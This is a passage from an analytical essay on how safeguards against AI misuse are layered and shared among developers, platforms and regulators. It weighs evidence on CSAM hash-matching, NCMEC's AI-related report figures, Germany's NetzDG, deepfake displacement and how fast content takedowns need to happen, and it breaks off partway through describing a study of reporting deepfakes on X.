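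Sexual deepfakes of adults are a harder case. The 2024 essay originally listed non-consensual intimate imagery as another exception, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured consented. Narayanan and Kapoor corrected the essay and now treat these pictures as a good example of their rule. But they also think it is worthwhile for a developer to make a model refuse all nude images, at least if the model is closed. The deciding factor is how much legitimate use a refusal would block, and a ban on nude pictures restricts ordinary users far less than a ban on emails.

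Defences nearer the victim are also particularly weak here, because takedowns and damages come only after someone has made the picture. The threat of punishment may deter some abusers beforehand. Potential victims can also avoid the harm by keeping their photographs out of the yearbook, but that puts the burden of defence on them.

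## The case for safeguards at several points at once

No single point of intervention catches every abuser, so supporters of layered defence want everyone along the chain to guard the part they control.

Engineers call this defence-in-depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science guided by more than 100 experts, compares it to how societies limit infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing all fail sometimes, but together they cut infections substantially. Safety researchers often draw the layers as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes must all line up for an accident to happen.

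AI developers already combine several safeguards within one product, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes. A broader version of this approach spreads safeguards across organisations that may have no dealings with each other, including suppliers of the materials a biological attacker would need. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* added societal resilience to its main research areas, partly because misuse of open-weight models is so hard to prevent.

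### Who controls what

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* describes how this work is divided for open-weight models among the original developers, the people who modify the models, the sites that host them and the companies that build apps on them. It grew out of a 2024 workshop that the non-profit held with the code-hosting company GitHub.

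To limit non-consensual intimate images, a developer can screen the training data, and whoever modifies the model can keep or add a content filter. A hosting site can remove model versions tailored to make such images. An app company can detect the images and let users report them, and social networks can limit their spread.

The map lists 15 measures, ten of which aim to prevent misuse before a model is in use. It lists the original developer as a lead actor for 12 of them and the people who modify models as lead actors for only one, although they can strip out the safeguards. Hosting sites can ban an account that uploads a harmful model, but people who download one may not need an account.

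Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal, defends the same division of labour in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). An AI model may write a command that deletes a database, but whoever sets up the software around it decides whether the command can run and whether a person must approve it. He compares this with road safety, where governments set standards for car makers, require drivers to pass a test, and license bars. He would block the release of a model only if it made catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

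However, companies further down the chain that control a model may not be competent to safeguard it. They can weaken it by accident, and Williams and colleagues warn that they may also lack the access they would need to build good safeguards.

### The arithmetic of independent layers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider's filter lets through 20% of attempts at misuse, a platform's checks let through 30% of what reaches them, and a defence near the victim lets through 50%. If the three fail independently, the share that gets past all of them is

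0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%.

No single layer comes close to that. But 3% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Someone who could make 20 independent attempts would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once, so the layers also need a way to stop people from trying again, such as closing their accounts.

The calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the safeguards always fail in the same cases, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them are useless. One safeguard that failed 1% of the time would then be better than all ten. Dung and Mai tentatively concluded that many methods for making AI systems behave safely share weaknesses, and the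 same arithmetic applies to safeguards against misuse.

### Casual and determined users

Safeguards against misuse tend to fail together because some people try much harder than others. Suppose 90% of attempts come from casual users, who get past each layer 5% of the time, and 10% come from determined ones, who get past each layer 90% of the time. The average leak per layer is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 90% = 13.5%.

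Someone who measured only that average and assumed the layers fail independently would expect 0.25% of attempts to get through all three. The true figure is 7.3%, almost 30 times as high.

| Layers passed | Casual attempts | Determined attempts | Total | Total predicted by independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One | 450 | 900 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Two | 23 | 810 | 833 | 182 |
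| Three | 1 | 729 | 730 | 25 |

Layers therefore stop casual misuse far better than determined misuse. Here they let through only one in 8,000 casual attempts but 73% of determined ones. Similarly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a model from hosting sites is a significant barrier to many casual users, but motivated users can still find copies elsewhere.

An abuser can also bypass several layers with a single decision. Switching from a hosted model to an open-weight one avoids the provider's input filter, output filter and account monitoring, however well each performed in tests.

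Testing each layer separately hides this problem. In the example, the third layer would stop 86.5% of misuse on its own, but behind the other two it stops only 12% of what reaches it. That is about 100 misuses, compared with 8,650 for the first layer, yet the third layer blocks about as much legitimate use as the first. If each layer wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate requests, the three together refuse about 3%.

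A layer that looks worse on average can be the better addition if it fails in different cases. If we replace the third layer with one that lets through half of all attempts, casual or determined, the number of successes falls to 416 instead of 730. A check on orders for a scarce material might work this way, because skill with AI doesn't help anyone get past it. Dung and Mai likewise argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method whose weaknesses differ from those of existing methods.

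Misuse that gets past every safeguard is far more serious when it involves biological weapons than when it is largely casual, as in the Grok episode.

### When a duty on one company lets another do less

Economists raise a different objection, that companies respond to each other's duties. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the researcher Benjamin Laufer asks readers to imagine a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their suppliers. The suppliers could relax their own checks, knowing that the restaurants had to inspect everything.

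The article is based on a mathematical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). In the model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and gives it some level of safety. A second company adapts the system into an application and can add more safety. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. Each company pays for the safety it adds, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount.

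In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level. If the companies split it equally, each one's profit is

½ × final safety − (safety it added)².

Without any rule, the developer and the application company each add 0.25, for a total safety level of 0.5, because beyond that point more safety would cost each company more than its half of the extra revenue. If a regulator requires only the application company to ensure that the product reaches at least 0.49, the developer can add nothing and leave the application company to make up the whole amount. The product then ends up slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

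| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Application company adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Application company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the application | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the application | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the model, 1 for the application | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

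The loss of safety here is tiny, and it happens only when the required level is below what the companies would have reached without a rule. A strict rule for the application company alone doubles the safety level, but the developer then contributes just enough to keep its partner from giving up, and takes all the profit. Duties on both companies achieve the same safety level and leave both better off than with no rule. The companies could not have reached this result by agreement, because each would have gained by cutting back once the other had committed. The objection is therefore an argument against a weak duty at one point and for strong duties at several.

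Laufer cautions that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. The model also fits some AI harms better than others. It assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, but a teenager depicted in a sexual deepfake is not the app's customer. It also assumes that the developer earns a share of the application's revenue, but many open-weight developers give their models away. The result applies most directly to a company that sells other businesses access to a hosted model.

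### The cheapest cost avoider and the gatekeeper

Lawyers have long debated which party should carry a duty when several could have prevented a harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave an influential answer in *The Costs of Accidents*. As the Federalist Society's *best cost avoider* explains, the party who can prevent the harm most cheaply, known as the cheapest cost avoider, should generally pay to prevent it. *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, by Pardolesi and Tassone, gives the wider aim as minimising the total cost of injuries, preventing them, spreading the losses and running the legal system.

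If the duty to prevent a harm falls on whoever can do so most easily, different harms call for safeguards at different points. A mail service can check a phishing link far more easily than a model developer can guess what an email is for. Rules that make banks repay victims of fraud follow similar reasoning. A developer who keeps child sexual abuse material out of the training data may prevent harm with less effort than thousands of platforms that each search for the resulting images.

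Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they might have prevented but neither committed nor mainly profited from. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. App stores and model-hosting sites are in a similar position, since they can refuse to carry a nudifier app or a harmful model. Holding them liable is attractive when the abuser is anonymous, abroad or unable to pay damages.

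However, gatekeeper liability is hard to justify in practice. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that it makes sense only if adding it to wrongdoers' own liability deters misconduct at a lower cost than the alternatives. Policymakers seldom have evidence of this. *The economics of platform liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022) adds that stricter liability can have unintended effects on a platform's prices, terms and investments. For instance, a hosting site that has to pay for every harmful model it misses, but loses little when it deletes a harmless one, has a reason to delete too many.

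Shared control makes the cheapest avoider even harder to identify. Suppose a harm costs 100, and a developer acting alone could prevent it for 60, while a platform acting alone could do so for 40. If the developer instead labelled its model's output for 5, the platform could then catch the harmful items for 10. The cheapest solution therefore costs 15 and requires both to act, even though the platform is the cheaper of the two acting alone. A duty on the platform would lead to this solution only if the platform could pay the developer to add the labels, and a platform has no contract with most of the developers whose output it carries.

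Courts usually decide who is liable after the harm has happened, so each company may bet that a judge will blame another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose. A regulator would remove some of that doubt by setting specific duties in advance, but it would need to know what each company can do and what that would cost.

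### How one safeguard can help another

Logs and provenance marks from hosted models can help police and platforms at later stages, and information from those stages can also help developers. For example, Partnership on AI recommends that developers check their training data against fingerprint lists of known CSAM.

Developers can also fingerprint a model by giving it an identifying pattern in its weights or an identifying unusual behaviour. If a harmful version appears on a hosting site, the fingerprint may help an investigator tell which model it came from. Later modifications can erase the fingerprint, so it is more likely to expose a careless user than a determined one. Incident reports help with a broader range of harms, because a developer who learns how people misused an earlier model can test the next one for the same problem.

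This help depends on companies telling each other what they find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that cloud providers, developers and hosting sites share little information, making it hard to tell which risks are most likely or most serious.

Sharing a fingerprint list also makes the layers less independent. Suppose three platforms use the same list, and it covers 80% of the abuse images in circulation. An image that is missing from the list passes all three, so together they let through 20%, the same as one platform would. Three independent lists with the same coverage would let through 0.8%. An innocent photograph added to the shared list by mistake would also trigger a match on every platform. A classifier would catch some of the images that the list misses.

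## Does matching known abuse images reduce abuse?

Companies have been comparing uploads with lists of known CSAM since 2009, so hash-matching has a much longer record than any filter on an AI model. It could reduce abuse in several ways. Each blocked copy leaves one fewer for strangers to view. A report can lead the police to someone who is abusing a child, and the risk of getting caught may deter others. But most of the published figures measure activity, such as the number of reports made, rather than changes in the amount of abuse.

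### What European providers found

Companies that scan private messages under the EU exemption allowing it must report how much they found and how often they were wrong. Governments must also report how many children the police identified and how many offenders the courts convicted. The European Commission compiled these reports in its November 2025 evaluation, for which five companies supplied figures.

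| Company | Found in 2023 | Found in 2024 | Error ratio, 2023 and 2024 | How the company calculated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,558 items | 1,824 items | 1.14%, 0.54% | Matches that reviewers rejected, as a share of all matches |
| LinkedIn | 2 items | 1 item | 0%, 0% | Restrictions reversed, as a share of appeals |
| Meta | 3.6 million items | 1.5 million items | 0.32%, 0.12% | Items restored after an appeal, as a share of all items it acted on |
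| Microsoft | Over 9,000 items | Over 5,800 items | None given | Microsoft said it had too little data |
| Yubo | 7,720 accounts | 4,484 cases | 20%, 13% | Automatically flagged cases in which moderators took no action |

The methods differ too much to rank the companies by these ratios. Google's ratio is the most informative about hash-matching because trained reviewers checked the matches, rejecting 28 of 3,410 over the two years. LinkedIn's 0% is based on zero reversals out of zero appeals.

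Users appealed about 7% of Meta's decisions in 2023, and 4.6% of those appeals succeeded. If the decisions nobody appealed were wrong as often, Meta's error rate would be 4.6%, about 14 times the published ratio. The real rate is probably lower, since people who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal.

None of these ratios shows how much CSAM the tools missed. Yubo's figures suggest that known images are a tiny part of the problem on some services. Of the 7,720 accounts Yubo suspended in 2023, two had shared known CSAM, 938 had shared new CSAM, and 6,780 had solicited or sexually exploited a child.

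### Children identified and offenders convicted

The governments' figures are harder to use. Together, the governments counted 20,071 identified children in 2022, 23,329 in 2023 and 22,473 in 2024. Germany accounts for 86% of the 2024 total, and its count may include cases with no connection to the internet. Malta's count rose from 6 in 2022 to 889 in 2023, then fell to 18 in 2024, because the 2023 figure came from a social welfare foundation instead of the police.

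Austria counted only the children its police identified from NCMEC reports, which came to 25 over three years from about 44,300 reports, or roughly one child per 1,800 reports. This ratio understates the value of scanning if several reports concern the same user, or if the child in a picture lives in another country. The reports helped police identify some children, but far fewer than the European totals suggest.

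Romania told the Commission that it had identified no Romanian victims because most of the material was already known internationally. Matching has this limit everywhere, since it finds only pictures that examiners have already seen, and the police may have rescued the child years ago. The person who holds the picture may be abusing another child, but the match alone does not reveal that.

More reports do not necessarily lead to more investigations. In Denmark the number of reports rose 44% between 2022 and 2024, from 7,556 to 10,918, while the number of cases the police opened fell 15%, from 2,474 to 2,097. The police may have run out of staff, or the extra reports may have been less useful.

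Only Estonia and Sweden confirmed that every conviction in their figures came from a case that began with an NCMEC report. Sweden had 123 such convictions in 2022, 95 in 2023 and 14 in 2024. Recent cases are the least likely to have reached a final judgment, so the fall may not be real. The number of reports is also uncertain. For 2022, NCMEC recorded 235,310 reports concerning Poland, while Poland recorded 145.

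The Commission nevertheless concluded that scanning appears to make a "significant contribution" to protecting a large number of children, including from ongoing abuse. It cited the thousands of children identified and the millions of images removed. Its data could not settle whether scanning is proportionate, but it argued against judging this by the number of children rescued, because abuse does so much damage to each child.

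Austria's figures alone support the claim that scanning protects some children. The claim that it protects many is weaker, because it rests on totals that include victims whom the police found in other ways. To judge whether scanning is proportionate, it would also help to know how many of the children the police would have found without it.

### What happened when scanning stopped

In December 2020 a change in EU privacy law removed the legal basis for scanning private messages, and Facebook switched off its detection in Europe. Reports to NCMEC involving EU accounts fell 58% in 18 weeks, which shows how heavily the reports depended on a few large services. We can't tell from this fall whether abuse itself rose or fell, because the companies had switched off the tools that detected it. The police lost leads, but nobody knows how many would have helped them find a child.

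Encryption later had a similar effect. NCMEC's reports from chat, messaging and email services in the EU fell 59%, from 831,700 in 2023 to 344,200 in 2024. Reports from social media and gaming platforms rose 12% over the same period, so the drop was concentrated where encryption was spreading.

If the police depended mainly on these reports to find victims, the number of identified children should have fallen too. It rose from 2,666 to 3,111, leaving out Germany and Malta, whose figures are the least comparable. This is a reason not to treat the number of reports as a measure of the number of children found, but it doesn't show that scanning is useless. Hungary's count jumped from 12 to 200 and Finland's from 526 to 1,045, which may reflect changes in record-keeping, and an investigation can take more than a year.

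The exemption lapsed again on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament voted against extending it. Germany's federal police, the BKA, had warned that reports would fall drastically, but *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) showed from official answers that they did not. In June the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day from the United States, and well over 10,000 a month. The numbers had dipped slightly, but the BKA said they often fluctuate and it could not link the dip to the lapse.

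Meister concludes that Europe does not need the exemption. But Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would keep scanning, relying on other legal grounds such as the EU's Digital Services Act or their own terms of service. The second gap cannot show what happens when scanning stops, because these large companies kept scanning after the law lapsed. The German total could also hide a fall at smaller companies, which may be less willing to take a legal risk. Monthly NCMEC figures for the whole EU, broken down by company, would show whether any company stopped scanning in April and resumed after lawmakers restored the exemption in July.

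About half of the reports to the BKA were not relevant under criminal law. This figure is not the error rate of hash-matching, although the German politician Donata Vogtschmidt called these false reports. American companies report what American law requires, and Sweden told the Commission that some of the reports it receives do not describe crimes under Swedish law. NCMEC also passes on suspected grooming, which hash-matching cannot confirm. Even so, the police received the private pictures or messages of people who had committed no crime.

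The restored exemption does not cover encrypted messaging services, according to CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026), so it is unlikely to bring back the reports that disappeared because of encryption.

### Repeated copies and current abuse

There is better evidence that the same files circulate repeatedly, which is the problem matching addresses. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos in 2025. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were unique. Pictures of one child have circulated for 20 years and appeared in NCMEC's submissions more than 1.4 million times.

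Companies can remove every copy they detect, so the 1.4 million detections may have prevented many views. But detection has not stopped offenders from sharing the pictures, which were still circulating after 20 years.

More companies could look for known abuse images. By the end of 2025 NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million fingerprints with 78 companies. More than 2,000 companies had registered to send reports, but just over 300 sent any that year, and five of them sent more than three quarters of the total. If a large platform blocks an offender's pictures, the offender may have many other places to try.

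Speed of removal is closer to an outcome, because a picture does more harm the longer people can see it. NCMEC sent companies more than 172,000 notices about pictures or text in 2025, and the companies took pictures and videos down in 2.6 days on average. That average could include a few pictures that stayed up for months, and it does not account for views before NCMEC sent the notice or copies that viewers saved.

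Few reports are about children in immediate danger. In 2025, NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 of 21.3 million reports as urgent, or about one in 400. It identified these reports through warnings from companies, internal alerts and manual review of chats and files. Hash-matching helps indirectly. It recognises copies of pictures that analysts have already labelled, so analysts can spend their time on newer material that may show a child whom nobody has found.

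Changes in the law can also greatly change the number of reports. The REPORT Act, a 2024 American law, made companies report suspected child sex trafficking and online enticement. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) records 8,480 trafficking reports from online platforms in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the rise to the new duty and believes the higher figure more realistically reflects a problem that already existed. For the same reason, the rise in grooming reports concerning the EU, from 32,303 in 2023 to 106,069 in 2024, does not show that grooming tripled.

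### The 1.5 million AI-related reports

NCMEC received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before. Most of the 2025 reports did not involve AI-made images, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, so the increase does not show a similar rise in AI-made abuse images.

| What the report concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's submissions, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
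| Users putting a CSAM file into an AI tool or altering it there, without a text prompt | Over 145,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | Over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM with an uploaded file and a text prompt | Over 30,000 |
| CSAM in training data, reported by other companies | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | Over 7,000 |
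| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 |

The rounded figures add up to about 1.43 million, slightly less than the total. Only 7,000 reports, about 0.5%, clearly involved a user who had generated or possessed AI-made CSAM. NCMEC sometimes combines these with the reports of attempts and altered files, for a total of more than 182,000. Most of the reports in that combined total involved someone putting an existing abuse file into an AI tool, which is serious but may not have produced a new picture.

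In the first half of 2025 NCMEC received 485,000 reports with a link to AI, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The New York Times published the figures under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon's reports came from scanning the data it used to train its own AI models, and the company later told Bloomberg that none of its reports involved AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that the reports became so misleading because NCMEC's form has a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies tick for anything from a newly generated picture to an old photograph in a training dataset.

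Many of Amazon's reports may not have involved abuse material. Amazon said it deliberately set its matching threshold low enough to produce "a high percentage of false positives". NCMEC could not check the reports because they contained neither the files nor their fingerprints. According to The Washington Times (2026), NCMEC told Senator Charles Grassley that none of Amazon AI Services' reports in 2025 were actionable.

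NCMEC and Amazon disagree about who was at fault. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), NCMEC's Fallon McNulty said the missing details made it impossible to trace the material and get it removed. Amazon replied that it did not have those details because of how it had obtained the data. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reports that Amazon also said it had warned NCMEC of this in 2024. Pfefferkorn blames Amazon for sending reports it knew were useless and NCMEC for keeping an ambiguous form. NCMEC told her it had begun a multi-year redesign, and has since noted that Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

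The scans may have done some good if they helped Amazon keep abuse images out of its models. The million reports don't measure that benefit, which depends on what Amazon removed from the training data.

Without Amazon, about 400,000 AI-related reports remain for 2025, six times the total for 2024. Some of that rise may be real. NCMEC's staff classed more than 158,000 images and videos received between 2023 and 2025 as AI-generated, while the companies that sent them had labelled only about 11,000 as such. The number of children known to have been harmed is much smaller than the 1.5 million reports. NCMEC knows of more than 275 who were depicted in AI-made CSAM and have since been identified. In many of those cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them.

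### Finding pictures that are on no list

Hash-matching misses AI-made images when they are new, and these images are a growing problem. The IWF found more AI-made images in the first half of 2026, including some of children under two, than in all of 2025, when it found 8,029 items. The 2026 count predates the EU's ban on systems that produce CSAM, so it could serve as a baseline for judging the ban if the IWF keeps searching in the same way.

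The number of images the IWF finds depends heavily on how it searches. In an earlier study cited by the Commission, its analysts found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to a single dark web forum in one month, over 3,000 of which showed criminal abuse. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) cautions that hotline figures reflect how much people detect and report, and may rise as more companies get better tools. ROOST makes free safety software and helped launch one new tool of this kind.

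That tool is an image classifier that OpenAI released on 16 November 2026, free to organisations it approves. OpenAI developed it with help from NCMEC. It gives a separate signal when a picture may be AI-generated. The published results come from OpenAI and companies that tried the classifier early, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

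| Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, on images that users uploaded | 48% fewer flags than its existing tool, for roughly the same number of abusive images |
| fal, which hosts AI image and video models | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM |
| invideo AI, a video-making service | One in four flagged cases led to a ban |
| SafetyKit, a content-moderation company | The classifier caught 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children |

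OpenAI's result mainly saves reviewers time. If the old tool flagged 1,000 pictures and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag about 520 and still find the 100. Reviewers would see 480 fewer pictures, most of them presumably innocent, but they would find no more children. A company with no classifier would gain more, because it finds almost none of the new images.

The partners' results measure different things. fal's 72% is the share of the classifier's most confident flags that were correct. SafetyKit's 90% is the share of one kind of material that the classifier caught. invideo AI's bans depend on the company's rules as well as on the classifier.

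OpenAI also published the classifier's results by age, race and sex, which no other maker of a CSAM classifier had done. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out a large racial gap in these results. The main signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images labelled as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups, so it was roughly two and a half to four times as likely to miss an image in the first group. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for disclosing this and want it to find the cause. Competing classifiers may be better or worse, but their makers do not publish such figures.

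The classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. OpenAI has called for independent comparisons of CSAM detection tools, and ROOST has begun research into their accuracy. Such comparisons would show which tool finds the most abuse images, but not how many children the police reach as a result.

### The data that could settle it

To learn whether matching leads them to children in danger, the police would have to track individual reports to their outcome. For each one, they could record whether it came from hash-matching, a classifier or a user's complaint, whether they already knew the suspect, and whether they found a child currently in danger. A sample of reports would be enough, but it would have to be large. At Austria's rate of one child per 1,800 reports, tracking 1,000 reports would probably find no children, while 50,000 would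 find about 28. Several countries would have to pool their records and keep them for years, since many cases take that long.

Repeated circulation is easier to study. A hotline could choose a fixed set of known pictures and search for them at regular intervals, on services that use matching and on services that don't. OpenAI and ROOST are about to give detection tools to companies that have never had them, and those companies will not all start on the same day. If copies disappear from each service as it starts matching and do not reappear elsewhere, matching reduces circulation. If they turn up in equal numbers on other services, matching only moves them. Nobody can run such searches inside private encrypted messages, so the results would apply mainly to publicly accessible material.

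New abuse is the hardest to measure, because most of it never reaches a hotline. Yearly anonymous surveys of young people would capture some of what scanning misses. If several countries had been running them in 2020, researchers could have looked for a change when Facebook stopped scanning in Europe but continued elsewhere. But the effect of matching might still have been too small to separate from those of the pandemic, which kept many children at home and online.

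## Does removing content from platforms reduce harm or move it?

The effect of removing content on street violence is easier to measure than its effect on child abuse, because police and charities keep records of attacks. Three economists used such records to study a German law that made social networks delete hate speech faster. Their study is one of the few on content removal that measure offline harm.

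### Germany's NetzDG and attacks on refugees

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) became law in October 2017. Under the act, social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany faced fines of up to €50 million if they failed to delete hateful posts within 24 hours of a complaint. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) examined whether attacks on refugees fell afterwards.

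The study compared municipalities by the number of residents who followed the Facebook page of the AfD, a far-right party. The page was a hub for anti-refugee posts, so if deleting such posts prevents violence, attacks should have fallen most where the page had the most followers. The data covered 10,080 incidents between 2016 and 2019, most of them damage to refugees' homes.

Before the law, attacks had followed similar trends in both kinds of municipality. Afterwards, places with one standard deviation more Facebook followers per head saw a 1% relative fall in attacks. Places with more AfD voters saw a relative rise once the researchers accounted for Facebook followers, which makes it unlikely that anti-refugee feeling had simply cooled in right-wing areas.

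The 1% figure is approximate. It comes from converting the number of attacks to a scale on which changes can be read as percentages only when the numbers are large, and most municipalities had no attacks in most quarters. The estimated fall of 0.009 is about 7.5% of the average on that scale, 0.12, so the true proportional effect could be several times larger than 1%.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues also compared Germany with a weighted mix of 21 other countries and estimated that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year. Lithuania made up 55% of the mix, but the result held without it. Homicides, which the law should not have affected, did not fall similarly.

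The law seems to have worked partly by making attacks harder to organise. Its estimated effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, although the researchers knew the number of attackers in only 9% of incidents. Surveys found no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees.

Counting attacks also accounts for displacement, because the attacks would have continued if extremists had moved to another network and organised there just as easily. Online measures are less informative. Refugee-related tweets by the most toxic quarter of users became 19% less toxic, but Twitter's archive excluded deleted tweets, so part of that fall came from the deletions themselves.

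The study can't separate the effect of deletions from the effects of users censoring themselves or social networks changing their recommendations. It also doesn't weigh the benefit against lost speech. Germany fell from third to seventeenth place in an expert index of freedom of expression between 2016 and 2020, and the researchers don't know whether the law contributed. In a later policy summary, *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) recommend clear, narrow rules based on existing law.

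### Closing a community or a site

Banning whole communities can reduce harmful activity on a platform. *X under Musk's leadership* cites an analysis that found hate speech fell across Reddit after the site banned several hate communities. But the fall alone doesn't show whether users changed their behaviour or took it elsewhere.

There is evidence that some of the harm moves elsewhere. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, cite studies in which banned users remained active on other sites, often less visible ones. They also note that the sexual deepfake site MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake community.

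MrDeepfakes closed on 5 May 2025. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two events as a single shock and studied three other sites where people share or request sexual deepfakes. They used trends in each site's other pornographic sections to estimate how much deepfake activity the site would have had without the shock.

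Activity through September 2025 was above the estimate on five of seven measures and showed no significant change on the other two. One forum had 737 more deepfake posts a week than expected. A request board on the anonymous forum 4chan gained 3,294 posts a week, and 86% of a sample of 1,000 threads there were requests for sexual deepfakes. Most of the requests seemed to concern private individuals, such as girlfriends, co-workers and classmates.

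Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro interpret this as displacement combined with overall growth, and growth probably explains much of it. MrDeepfakes had received about 49,000 posts in seven years, roughly 130 a week, so its former users could hardly account for 737 extra posts a week on one forum unless MrDeepfakes had become much busier towards the end. Posts on that forum also began rising in mid-March, before either event. Ordinary pornography is an imperfect comparison because better AI tools would have increased the number of deepfakes anyway.

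The study is therefore stronger evidence that the shock did not suppress deepfakes than it is that users moved. It also tests only the closure and the threat of the new law, because the law did not yet require platforms to remove anything.

### How fast a platform has to act

*The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) models harmful posts much as epidemiologists model infections. Each harmful post directly prompts an average of *n* others, which prompt more in turn. If *n* is below 1, the chain eventually dies out, after an average of 1/(1 − *n*) posts including the original.

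Now suppose the platform deletes every harmful post after a fixed delay, by which time each has prompted only *m* others. The average chain shrinks to 1/(1 − *m*) posts, so

share of harm prevented = (*n* − *m*) / (1 − *m*).

If each post prompts an average of 0.8 responses, the average chain has five posts. Deleting each post after it has prompted half of its responses lowers that average to 0.4 and prevents 67% of the harm. If the average is only 0.4 to begin with, deletion at the same point prevents 25%. Deletion therefore prevents the most harm for posts that spread the furthest, because it also prevents the later posts in the chain.

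How quickly a platform must act depends on a post's half-life, the time it takes to receive half of its direct responses. Schneider and Rizoiu cite estimates of 24 minutes for Twitter, 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube.

The paper's model was fitted to tweets from late 2022 with two hashtags often linked to harmful content. In this table, the results for a 24-hour delay come from the paper, and the others apply its formula to the same median values.

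| Time until deletion | Harm prevented, #climatescam | Harm prevented, #americafirst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 47% | 23% |
| 24 hours | 29% | 13% |
| 48 hours | 26% | 12% |
| 1 week | 20% | 9% |

Most of the benefit of removing content is lost within the first day, so shortening a deadline from 48 hours to 24 achieves much less than shortening it from 24 hours to one. Schneider and Rizoiu took the 24-hour limit from the European rules they were assessing, but *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) explains that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to remove illegal content "expeditiously", without a fixed deadline.

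The model may overstate the value of late deletion. In the model, interest in a post fades very slowly after the initial burst, and about 14% of the direct responses to a typical #climatescam tweet arrive more than a day later. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) found that 90% of engagement with Facebook posts from around the time of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol came within 30 hours of posting. When Facebook began deleting older posts nearly a week after the attack, it prevented less than 1% of their predicted engagement. The platform and the measure differ from the model's, but the gap between 1% and 20% is large.

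Schneider and Rizoiu also assume that the platform deletes every harmful response on time and that nobody reposts the material elsewhere. They count posts rather than the harm people suffer. A sexual deepfake can do serious harm once a single classmate has seen and saved it, so even deleting it within an hour may be too late. On a pornographic site where people search for a victim by name, the picture may attract viewers for years, so a late deletion is still worthwhile.

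### Two kinds of complaint about the same pictures

Platforms can act quickly when the law requires it. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on X with AI-generated nude pictures of five women who do not exist. They posted each picture ten times, for a total of 50 posts from ten accounts, and waited at least ten days to see whether X would remove any without a complaint. Then they reported all 50 in the women's names.

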